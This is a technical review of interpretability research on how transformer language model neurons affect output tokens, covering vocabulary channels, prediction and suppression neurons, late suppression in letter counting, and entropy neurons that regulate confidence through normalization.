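The output test favors descriptions that fit the text generated under amplification, which can be up to 25 tokens long. This is reasonable for steering a model, but it measures effects on the next token only indirectly. The main results also average over layers, so they don't show how much better the projection alone would do in the final layer.

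### Separating the concepts that one neuron mixes

A short label works badly for a neuron that promotes several unrelated groups of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate such groups using only the model's weights. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for nearby vectors whose projections concentrate on a few tokens. They call these vectors "vocabulary channels".

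They measure concentration by kurtosis. If z is the list of token scores, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If 500 of the 1,000 score 1, it is −2. Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme scores because it raises each score's distance from the mean to the fourth power.

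To check that high kurtosis goes with a single clear concept, Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier work had identified as encoding one concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, because these concept neurons were known for the clear patterns in their vocabulary projections. Changes during training are better evidence that kurtosis measures something real. In OLMo-2-7B, the median kurtosis was near zero at the start and rose sharply early in training, most of all in the middle and final layers.

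For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a channel v that minimizes

loss = −λ log(1 + Kurt(U · v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards concentration. The rest, one minus the cosine similarity, penalizes channels that point away from the original vector, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, the search could return any direction with high kurtosis, even one unrelated to the neuron.

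The method doesn't adjust v directly. It learns a vector h and reflects w in the plane perpendicular to h:

v = w − 2 × (w · h) / (h · h) × h

A reflection keeps the length of w and changes only its direction. A rotation would need two reflections, and Avrahamy and colleagues tried that too, with virtually identical results. This is expected, because one reflection can already reach every possible channel. For any target v with the same length as w, setting h = w − v gives the reflection that turns w into v. The method therefore has to learn only h, which has as many entries as the residual stream.

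Repeated searches tend to find the same channel, so after each search ROTATE sets the most extreme token scores to zero and starts again, up to 50 times per weight vector. In one comparison over 20 searches, the channels accounted for 78% of the original vector's length with this masking and 19% without it. Four runs from different random starting points found largely the same channels, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

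A simpler procedure would be to treat a neuron's top 50 tokens as one concept, hide them, take the next 50, and so on. This did worse than chance in a small test on 20 Gemma neurons, so reading further down the original list doesn't recover what ROTATE finds.

#### Tests on the input side

Most of the tests concern the gate weights, so they show what activates a neuron, not what it promotes. For each channel, a language model wrote a description from the top tokens and activating texts. It then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fitted. For comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 15 sparse-autoencoder features that best matched each neuron's weights. They described these features the same way, and also tried existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a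 public database.

| Source of descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder features, same description method | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Autoencoder features, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

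ROTATE did best in all four layers, though more than half of its channels failed in Gemma. In another test, a judge model was given a text that activated the neuron and picked the matching channel's description out of five. It was right 49% to 60% of the time for ROTATE and 36% to 49% for the autoencoder features. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. ROTATE also had up to 50 channels per weight vector, compared with 15 autoencoder features, so it had more chances to fit a given text.

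Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate weights. They assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating examples to the channel that best matched the model's state at that point. Removing that channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different one barely changed it. The second result is more informative, because removing the channel that best matches the state is bound to cause some drop.

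#### What the output channels show

For output vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes. They gave the model a prompt that repeats words, replaced one token's vector with the neuron's output vector, and let the model generate text. Then they removed a channel from the output vector and repeated the procedure. The share of generated tokens in the channel's top 50 fell by 87% to 90%. When they removed a different channel instead, the share rose by 14% to 24% on average, with large variation between channels.

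This shows that the model can decode separate concepts from one output vector, but under conditions very different from the neuron's normal operation. A typical output vector in Gemma is about a hundred times shorter than a token embedding, so the researchers multiplied it by 400 before inserting it ahead of the first layer. All the layers then processed it, which doesn't happen to the output of a final-layer neuron. The tests also didn't include any final-layer neurons.

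Another of their results is a reason for caution about reading channels as lists of promoted tokens. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma, they looked up the ranks of each channel's top 50 tokens in the neuron's original projection. About 97% were outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They rightly take this as evidence that channels reveal tokens that ordinary projection misses. But the neuron may not promote those tokens, because the parts of its output vector add up before they reach the logits. If one channel adds 3 to the score of "ride" and the rest of the vector subtracts 3, the neuron has no direct effect on "ride".

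The rank check covered only gate vectors, so it's unclear how often this happens in output vectors. Either way, for a final-layer neuron, a channel is at most a way to organize the full projection. Channels may matter more in earlier layers, where a later neuron can respond to only one part of the vector.

#### From channels back to descriptions

ROTATE produces dozens of channels per weight vector, so Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model merge the channels' descriptions into one or two short texts per neuron. On 150 Llama neurons, a judge model usually chose these merged descriptions over ones based on texts that activate the neuron, even when those also used top tokens. The advantage was largest on texts with moderately high activations. On texts with the highest activations, ROTATE and the descriptions based on both texts and tokens were nearly tied.

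The judge was told to pick a description if at least one of its themes explained the example, and not to count extra themes against it. This favors long lists, but they can still lose. For one neuron active on the word "poem", ROTATE's description mentioned code snippets, word endings, Slavic fragments and coupons, and the judge preferred the rival description, "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation".

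Avrahamy and colleagues also note that their method can find only directions that line up with the vocabulary. Neurons that adjust the model's confidence or track position may have no such directions.

### Errors that come from the vocabulary

Some patterns in a token list reflect the vocabulary more than the neuron. The most visible are word fragments. One GPT-2 neuron, which Geva and colleagues picked by hand for an experiment on reducing toxic text, has "transparency", "disclosure", "parency", "iquette" and "humility" among its top ten tokens. It's easy to guess that "parency" and "iquette" are the ends of "transparency" and "etiquette", but many fragments are much harder to identify.

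Spelling variants cause the opposite problem by making a list look more meaningful than it is. For another neuron from the same experiment, eight of the ten top tokens are forms of "thank" and "thanks" that differ only in capitals or in characters like a leading space. These would pass the four-token rule even though they are essentially one word. WikiLM's vocabulary of whole words avoids fragments, which may partly explain why it scored higher than GPT-2 in the annotation study, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

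Rare tokens are a less obvious source of error. A tokenizer's vocabulary usually comes from different text than the model's training data, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. Byte-pair encoding, the method that builds most vocabularies, adds more rare tokens because it repeatedly merges neighboring pieces and keeps the pieces it merged. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, give the example of "TheNitrome", which is left over from the username "TheNitromeFan". They used the weights of many models to look for under-trained tokens, tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, and confirmed those that the model would hardly produce even when a prompt called for them. They confirmed 49 in GPT-2 Medium, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in the original Gemma 2B.

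Under-trained tokens typically make up only 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, but the 49 in GPT-2 Medium could fill a top-30 list. They also tend to appear together. At every training step, the model learns to lower the scores of tokens that are not the right answer. A token that is never right gets only this downward push, so Land and Bartolo expect the unembedding rows of all such tokens to move in a similar direction. If a neuron's output vector points along this direction, the under-trained tokens rise or fall as a group. The neuron may then look like one for strange usernames, although the probabilities of these tokens are so small that it barely affects them.

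Avrahamy and colleagues ran into this problem when their search kept converging on under-trained tokens, and they now exclude known ones from the start. They blame the "extreme norms" (lengths) of the tokens' vectors. Land and Bartolo's account suggests the shared direction instead, which explains the problem better. In models with separate input and output matrices, Land and Bartolo expect unused tokens to have unusually short input vectors, and a short unembedding row would give a score near zero for every neuron. But if about 1% of tokens get one score and the rest get another, the kurtosis is high, as in the example with 10 tokens out of 1,000.

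The unembedding matrix also amplifies some directions more than others. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applied singular value decomposition to this matrix in three models. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest singular value is 410 and the next is 107. If a neuron's output vector had equal components along these two directions, the first component would change the scores almost four times as much as the second.

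The tokens at the end of that direction are old English spellings with the long s, such as "itſelf" and "Monſieur". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several of the leading directions promote Korean characters, and in GPT-OSS-120B the strongest one promotes punctuation and common words. If these tokens appear at the top of a neuron's list, the cause may be a small component along a strongly amplified direction.

Miyashita analyzed only the matrix and did not project any neurons, so it is unclear how often this distorts real lists. The analysis also leaves out the final normalization's weights, and it lists tokens from only one end of each direction, although which end counts as the top is arbitrary. Part of a strong direction may shift every logit equally, which doesn't change the probabilities. A practical check is to project random vectors and other neurons from the same layer. Tokens that rank at the top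 for many of them are poor evidence for a label on any one neuron.

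## Sorting late-layer neurons into those that raise and those that lower tokens

Many neurons near the output have their main effect at the bottom of their ranked token list, where a small group of tokens has strongly negative scores. The highest scores are barely above average and may belong to unrelated tokens, so a label based on the top tokens would miss the main effect. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, use the shape of the full score distribution to distinguish these neurons from those whose main effect is at the top. A program can therefore choose which end of the list to read before anyone inspects the tokens.

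### The shape of a token list

Gurnee and colleagues describe three kinds of neuron. A prediction neuron raises a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers such a set. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary into two large groups, raising one and lowering the other.

One prediction neuron in a 24-layer GPT-2 raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of the same numbers, and another lowers those of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. One partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. In GPT-2's vocabulary a leading space usually marks a new word, so this neuron in effect favors starting a new word over continuing the current one.

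Three statistics of the token scores separate these kinds: variance, kurtosis and skew. Skew measures how lopsided a list is. For scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Skew(z) = average of ((z − μ) / σ)³

Kurtosis has a fourth power in place of the cube, so it treats extreme scores on both sides alike. The cube keeps the sign. Some made-up lists of 1,000 scores show how the statistics work together:

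| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at +3, the rest at 0 (prediction) | 0.089 | 9.8 | 95 |
| 10 tokens at −3, the rest at 0 (suppression) | 0.089 | −9.8 | 95 |
| 500 tokens at +1, 500 at −1 (partition) | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Bell curve with standard deviation 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

High kurtosis identifies the first two lists, and the sign of the skew distinguishes one from the other. Variance can't separate either list from the bell curve, but it does identify the partition neuron.

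The skew of a neuron's effects on the logits distinguishes raising a small group of tokens from lowering one, even though the softmax ignores any constant added to all logits. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, lowering 10 tokens by 3 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the other 990 by 3. Adding a constant doesn't change the skew, so it is negative in both cases, meaning that the small, extreme group lies below the rest of the vocabulary.

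The labels describe a neuron's effect only when its activation is positive, and a gated neuron has the opposite effect when its activation is negative.

The statistics also don't show whether the extreme tokens have anything in common. For example, a group of under-trained tokens at the top of a list produces high kurtosis and positive skew too. Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automated tests to look for coherent sets. Each test splits the vocabulary by a property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variance in the scores the split explains. In the first made-up list, a property shared by exactly those 10 tokens would explain all of the variance.

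### Prediction neurons first, suppression neurons last

Gurnee and colleagues looked for where each kind lies in five copies of the 24-layer GPT-2, trained with different random seeds. For every neuron, they calculated the cosine similarity between its output vector and each token's unembedding row, then the skew and kurtosis of these values. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a neuron's label depends on the direction of its output vector and not on how strongly the neuron can raise or lower tokens.

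All five copies had nearly the same profile. Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the network, and at the very end suppression neurons suddenly became much more numerous.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, which could conceivably produce such a pattern by itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five models from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. They found largely the same results in these models, which have 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

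The paper also reports a search for "universal" neurons, which are active on the same inputs in all five copies of the model. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy passed the threshold. Almost all of those in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons, so training seems to produce these roles reliably, even if most individual neurons have no clear counterpart in another copy.

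Later work extends the depth profile to other architectures in less detail. Gerstner and Schütze applied the same categories to OLMo-7B, a gated model, and report that prediction and suppression neurons tend to appear in its last layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) looks at models that run one block of layers several times. In most of them, these neurons tend to lie in a final block that runs only once. Ouro is an exception. It has them inside the repeated block, so the block's early layers have to turn a state that already resembles a token prediction back into one they can process. The usual arrangement avoids this conversion, which suggests that closeness to the output matters more than the number of layers that have already run.

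The sorting depends on structure that training creates. Avrahamy and colleagues found that kurtosis in OLMo-2-7B rose early in its 4 trillion tokens of training and later leveled off. The highest values were around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers, and several other model families showed a similar pattern across layers. But kurtosis has no sign, so these measurements can't show whether suppression neurons also form later in training than prediction neurons.

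### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, fit the depth profile into a broader account of what happens at each depth. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighboring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, although interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other measurements, they propose four stages:

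1. **Detokenization:** The first layers combine neighboring tokens into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering:** The model builds up information about the text, but its logit-lens predictions hardly get closer to the final one.
3. **Prediction ensembling:** From about halfway, feed-forward layers turn this information into candidate tokens, and prediction neurons appear.
4. **Residual sharpening:** At the end, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the model removes features that would add noise to the prediction.

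"Ensembling" here means that many components separately push toward an answer, so losing one does little damage. This fits both the small effect of deleting a middle layer and the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that several neurons often promote or suppress the same set of tokens.

The evidence for the last stage is weaker. Lad and colleagues counted neurons with the earlier paper's procedure on two of the same model families, and the two papers share an author, so the new counts don't independently confirm the earlier ones. They also list sensitivity to deleting and swapping layers as a sign of the final stage, but swapping the last two layers leaves the predictions of GPT-2 models largely intact, though it ruins those of Pythia models.

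The entropy of the logit-lens distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over tokens, changes at about the depth where suppression neurons become common. This correlation doesn't establish that the neurons cause the change. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and warn that the stages overlap and individual tokens may follow a different course.

### Why suppression might come last

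Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons are, oddly, more active when the next token is one they suppress. A neuron that lowers the probability of years, for example, is far more active when the next token is a year, so it makes the correct prediction less likely.

Their explanation is that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence, the earlier layers give years a total probability of 60%, but a year actually follows only 40% of the time. A neuron that lowers the logit of every year by 0.81 brings the total down to 40%. The average negative log-probability for whether a year comes next then falls from 0.754 to 0.673. Predictions get worse in the 40% of cases where a year follows, but the improvement in the other 60% outweighs this.

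This would also explain why suppression neurons come after prediction neurons. A suppression neuron can correct an overconfident prediction only after earlier layers have built it, so it cannot respond to prediction neurons in its own layer. The final layers are the best place for this correction because no later layers can disturb the result.

The explanation is plausible, but the activation pattern doesn't prove it. A neuron that responds to date-like contexts for any reason would also be more active before years. Showing that suppression neurons improve calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) would require removing them and checking whether the model becomes overconfident about the tokens they suppress.

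It is also unclear whether suppression sharpens or softens the prediction. Lowering a group of unlikely tokens concentrates probability on the most probable token, which fits the name "residual sharpening", whereas lowering the most probable token itself usually spreads probability out. Gurnee and colleagues write that suppression neurons sharpen the distribution or make it better calibrated, which allows for both effects. The skew of a neuron's token list can't show which effect the neuron has, because it doesn't show which tokens are most probable when the neuron is active.

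### The case for promotion

Two years earlier, Geva and colleagues had argued that feed-forward layers build predictions mainly by promoting tokens. They took 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text and followed the top-ranked token through the layers of WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2, reading the ranking from the residual stream before and after each feed-forward block. They compared two kinds of event:

- **Saturation:** A feed-forward block moves the model's eventual answer to first place, where it stays until the end. For example, "dog" rises from third place to first and remains there.
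- **Elimination:** A block pushes the leading token out of first place. For each example, they chose the block where the leading token fell furthest.

For each event, the table covers the ten neurons with the largest contributions, measured as the size of the activation times the length of the output vector. A neuron's score is the amount it added to the logit of the token that rose or fell. The table gives the highest, average and lowest of the ten scores, each averaged over all events.

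| Model | Event | Highest | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Tokens that rise to first place get a much stronger upward push from at least one neuron than falling tokens do. Falling tokens get upward and downward pushes of similar size, which nearly cancel. Geva and colleagues conclude that falling tokens are not pushed down directly, and that the top tokens are those that get strong upward pushes from a few dominant neurons.

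The events clearly differ, but the conclusion goes somewhat beyond what that difference supports. A token with an average score of 0.1 still becomes less probable if the same ten neurons add an average of 1 to its competitors. The comparison covers only the token whose probability rises or falls, so it can't show whether neurons lowered that token's score or raised its competitors' scores more.

Looking only at the top ten neurons may also miss much of the increase in a token's logit. In GPT-2's saturation events, ten randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had an average score of 0.01, compared with 1.3 for the top ten. But a layer has 4,096 neurons. At 0.01 each, the 4,086 outside the top ten would add about 41 to the token's logit, compared with 13 from the top ten. This total is very rough because the 0.01 is rounded, and part of it may be a constant that every token receives. Still,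 it isn't clear that the dominant neurons alone determine the outcome.

The choice of events matters even more for the comparison with suppression neurons, because Geva and colleagues counted saturation events only before the last layer, and the balance shifts toward suppression in the last layer. That layer also matters for the final choice. In a larger sample of 10,000 examples, GPT-2's eventual answer settled into first place in layer 24, its last, about 34% of the time, and in layer 23 another 15%. In WikiLM, the last layer accounted for 15%.

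### Extreme vectors in the last layers

In a separate analysis, Geva and colleagues took the token that was leading before each layer's feed-forward block and measured how much the layer's ten dominant neurons added to its logit. Through most of the network, the average contribution was zero or above. In the last layers (23 and 24 of GPT-2, 14 to 16 of WikiLM), the contributions spread out in both directions, and some dominant neurons strongly lowered the leading token's logit.

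To find the neurons behind these extremes, they grouped all output vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction. They then checked which clusters appeared when a neuron's score for the leading token was above 10 or below −10 in GPT-2, or above 5 or below −5 in WikiLM. A small set of clusters accounted for the extreme scores. These clusters contained roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 (1.7% of its output vectors) and 700 in WikiLM (1.1%).

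Some of these vectors lie in the upper layers and promote generally unlikely tokens, such as rare words. The others are spread over all layers and promote common tokens, such as function words. Both groups are active mostly when the input has at most three tokens, or when the next token is easy to guess, like the period at the end of a sentence.

Some final-layer neurons promote rare words even when the answer is obvious. Geva and colleagues suggest that such neurons pass the prediction along without changing the top tokens, and the arithmetic of the softmax shows how this could work. Suppose a neuron lowers the logit of every plausible token by 8 and raises the logits of rare tokens by 2. The plausible tokens keep their order and relative probabilities. The rare tokens gain 10 relative to them, but if their total probability was one in 100 million, it rises only to about 0.02%. The neuron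 therefore barely changes the prediction, even though it has a large negative score for the leading token.

### How far the two accounts agree

Both papers studied a 24-layer GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues counted more promoting than suppressing neurons in the second half of the network, with a change at the very end, and Geva and colleagues found mostly nonnegative average scores until the last two layers. Gurnee and colleagues present their result as a refinement of the older claim, in which late feed-forward layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts. The two accounts are compatible for the network as a whole, but the title of the 2022 paper is misleading for the final layer because it mentions only promotion.

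The two papers don't necessarily describe the same neurons. Geva and colleagues measured a neuron's effect on the leading token in actual text, while Gurnee and colleagues measured the shape of its effects across the whole vocabulary, without any text. Gurnee and colleagues would classify a neuron that lowers year tokens as a suppression neuron, but it would appear among Geva and colleagues' negative scores only when it is dominant and a year is the leading token. If a neuron strongly raises a small group of rare tokens, its effects have positive skew, so Gurnee and colleagues would classify it as a prediction neuron even if it lowers the leading token.

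Labeling a final-layer neuron therefore starts with checking the skew. If the skew is strongly negative, the informative tokens for positive activations are at the bottom of the list. One has to calculate the neuron's logit changes on real text to find out whether it lowers a likely answer.

### A recent case: counting letters

Late layers that lower plausible tokens will sometimes lower the correct one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why language models fail at counting letters. They gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with answers balanced between 1, 2 and 3. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

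The residual stream nevertheless contained the information needed to count. For each letter, Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict its count in the word from the residual stream. At the word's last token, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even on words that were not in the training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information was lost between the two positions.

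To find where the answer goes wrong, they applied the logit lens before and after each block, using about 100 prompts that the model answered incorrectly. At each point they measured

gap = p(answer the model gives) − p(correct answer)

and attributed any increase to the block in between. The components responsible differed between the two models they examined most closely:

| Component | Increase in gap, Qwen2.5-3B | Increase in gap, Llama 3.2 3B |
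|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, next-to-last layer | about 4 points | negligible |
| Attention, final layer | about 9 points | about 0.2 points |
| Feed-forward block, final layer | about 8 points | about 7.5 points |

In Llama, the final feed-forward block accounts for nearly all of the late increase, while in Qwen, final-layer attention contributes slightly more than the final feed-forward block. Suppression neurons alone could therefore explain at most part of the increase in Qwen.

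Even for the feed-forward blocks, the results don't show that suppression neurons are responsible, because Datta and colleagues measured whole blocks and attention heads, not individual neurons. The gap also grows when a block raises the wrong answer, so a prediction neuron for "1" would produce the same result as a suppression neuron for "2". It can even grow when the model's preference between the two answers stays the same. If the wrong answer's logit stays 1 higher than the correct one's while a block raises their combined probability from 10% to 90%, the gap grows from 4.6 to 41.6 points. The difference between the two logits would avoid this last problem. Datta and colleagues use a version of it in their patching experiments, but not to locate the suppression.

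Those experiments ran the model on an altered prompt and replaced one component's output with its output from the original prompt. If a component helps with counting, this should restore the original answer. For one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, the replacement made the answer worse by 10% to 15%. The paper cites this head as evidence of late suppression and describes it as part of the final layer, but labels it layer 32, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers. Either the label or the description is wrong, so the head is weak support for a claim about the final layer in particular.

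The classifier results may not be evidence of suppression. A trained classifier can find a count in directions of the residual stream that have little to do with the tokens "1", "2" and "3". If the model never uses this information to raise the correct digit's logit, late layers have no correct prediction to suppress. They may instead add a default answer where the evidence is weak. To tell these cases apart, one could check whether the correct digit ranks first in the logit lens before the last layers, then remove individual final-layer neurons and see whether that digit becomes the model's top prediction.

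## Final-layer neurons that change confidence more than the choice of token

Some final-layer neurons have a nearly flat vocabulary projection, which gives almost every token the same score, so neither end of the list is informative. The formula for d_w predicts that these neurons have almost no effect on the output, but removing one can noticeably change the model's probabilities. This is because the formula holds the normalization scale fixed, and these neurons act mainly by changing that scale. Gurnee and colleagues called them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output distribution while leaving the ranking of tokens largely intact.

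### From a longer vector to a flatter distribution

An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so it has little direct effect on the logits. But the vector also increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides the stream by a larger number. This shrinks the differences between logits, and the softmax spreads probability more evenly across tokens.

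If the neuron's contribution is perpendicular to the rest of the residual stream and r times as long, the scale grows from s to

s′ = s × √(1 + r²)

With r = 0.75, the scale grows by a factor of exactly 1.25. In the four-token example it would rise from 3 to 3.75, and every logit would be divided by 1.25. The logarithms of the probabilities can stand in for the logits here, because the two differ only by a constant:

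| Token | Probability before | Logit | Logit / 1.25 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.555 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.30 | −1.204 | −0.963 | 0.301 |
| C | 0.15 | −1.897 | −1.518 | 0.173 |
| D | 0.05 | −2.996 | −2.397 | 0.072 |

The order stays the same, and the entropy rises from 1.14 to 1.21 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Four equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 1.39. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty in systems that retrieve documents, compares the effect to raising the softmax temperature, which divides all logits by the same number.

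The comparison is exact for RMSNorm. LayerNorm usually adds its learned offset after the division, so the offset's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest. Two tokens with nearly equal logits can therefore swap ranks, but a large reordering is unlikely unless the scale changes a lot.

The sign of the activation matters less for these neurons than for neurons that promote tokens. A perpendicular contribution lengthens the residual stream by the same amount whether the neuron adds its vector or subtracts it. But the sign matters if other components have already written along the same direction. If their contributions sum to −4 and the neuron adds 3, only −1 remains, so the scale falls and the distribution becomes sharper.

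### How to find entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out this mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. As they recount, Katz and Belinkov noticed such neurons in 2023 and speculated that the neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues then showed that raising these neurons' activations changes entropy more than raising those of other neurons. Neither group explained how a neuron with so little effect on the logits could change entropy this much.

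Stolfo and colleagues looked for final-layer neurons with a long output vector and a flat projection. They measured flatness by the variance of the cosine similarity between the output vector v and each token's unembedding row:

LogitVar(v) = variance over tokens w of cos(U_w, v)

A low value alone might mean that the neuron does nothing. A long vector suggests that the neuron has a use, because training penalizes large weights and should have shrunk the vector otherwise. In the smallest GPT-2, six of the 3,072 final-layer neurons stood out on both measures, and Stolfo and colleagues studied these in detail.

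They then applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, as Miyashita did later, but looked at the weakest directions instead of the strongest. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the singular values drop sharply to near zero around number 755, which leaves about a dozen directions that hardly affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these an effective null space. A true null space contains the vectors that a matrix maps to exactly zero. The six neurons write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

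This is surprising because the matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257 scores, so it could use every direction. One possible cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. The comparison covers only the matrix in one pair of small models, so it doesn't show that dropout produces more entropy neurons.

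The near-null space also gives a second way to find them. For each neuron, one can calculate

ρ = length of the part of v in the near-null space / length of v

In GPT-2, the neurons with the highest ρ were also the ones whose effect depended most on normalization.

### Ablation with the scale free and then frozen

To test whether the neurons act through the normalization scale, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, which changes the final residual stream from x to x′. They measured the total effect by recomputing the normalization for x′, and the direct effect by dividing x′ by the scale measured for x. For each effect, they averaged the size of the change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text.

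Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen final-layer neurons, but it made a substantial difference for the six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect of an entropy neuron was only a small fraction of its total effect. Treating the scale as fixed therefore works as an approximation for ordinary final-layer neurons but not for these six.

To compare neurons, they used

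share through normalization = 1 − direct effect / total effect

This number isn't a true share, because both effects are averages of absolute changes. Suppose that, on some token, removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.3 directly and lowers it by 0.2 through the change in scale. The total effect is 0.1 and the direct effect is 0.3, so the formula gives −2. The formula works well when the direct effect is small, which is the case it was designed to detect.

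By this measure, about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect went through normalization in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Neurons that write mostly into the near-null space exist in all these families, but in Pythia and Gemma they evidently also change the logits directly, so they are not purely confidence neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues also removed the final-layer neurons of Llama 2 7B one at a time on 4,000 tokens. They recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the top token changed. A group of neurons that depended on normalization changed the entropy but hardly affected the top token.

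#### When less confidence helps

A flatter distribution raises the loss when the model's top prediction is right and lowers it when that prediction is wrong. In the four-token example, the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token, rises by 0.10 if that token is A but falls by 0.36 if it is D. Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-2's neuron 2378, one of the six. When they capped its activation at its average, loss fell slightly on tokens that the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron's high activation reduced the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B behaved similarly.

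They describe this as hedging. Hedging explains why training might keep such neurons, but it only improves predictions on average if the rest of the model is overconfident. If the four tokens really occur 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, flattening the distribution raises the average loss slightly.

### Repeated text as a case study

Repetition makes models very confident. When a passage occurs twice, attention heads called induction heads look up what followed the current token the first time and predict it again. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens, doubled them, and followed GPT-2's six entropy neurons through both halves. (The paper gives the number of passages as 100 in one place and 500 in another.)

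In the second half, loss and entropy fell as expected, and the average activation of four of the six neurons changed substantially. The researchers then capped each neuron at its average activation from the first half. Capping neuron 2378 stopped its extra activation from reducing the model's confidence, and entropy fell by up to another 70%. In 1,000 natural texts that repeated a six-token phrase, this further drop was at most 20%.

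Capping two of the other neurons, 584 and 2123, raised entropy slightly, so their extra activation had made the model more confident, even though they also write into the near-null space. This could happen if their vectors partly cancel something already in that space, as in the example with −4 and 3, but the paper doesn't test that explanation. A flat projection and a long vector therefore show that a neuron changes confidence, but not whether it raises or lowers it.

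Neuron 2870 was strongly active only during the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying the earlier text is still risky. For example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may well introduce someone else.

To check whether induction heads cause these activations, Stolfo and colleagues forced individual heads to attend only to the first token of the sequence, as many heads do when they have nothing to copy. For the strongest induction head, this reduced neuron 2378's activation from about 9 to about 4. Doing the same to other heads in those layers had little effect.

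They also replaced that head's output with its average over repeated text. The average doesn't indicate which token to copy, but the neuron's activation fell only to about 8, so the head seems to affect the neuron mostly through a general signal that the text is repeating. This signal isn't sufficient by itself, because inserting the same average into the first half had little effect on the activations. It also seems to reach the neuron indirectly. For most of the six neurons, the largest direct contributions came from later components, including the feed-forward blocks in layers 8 to 10, and the induction heads' direct contribution often lowered the activation.

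### Neurons that follow token frequency

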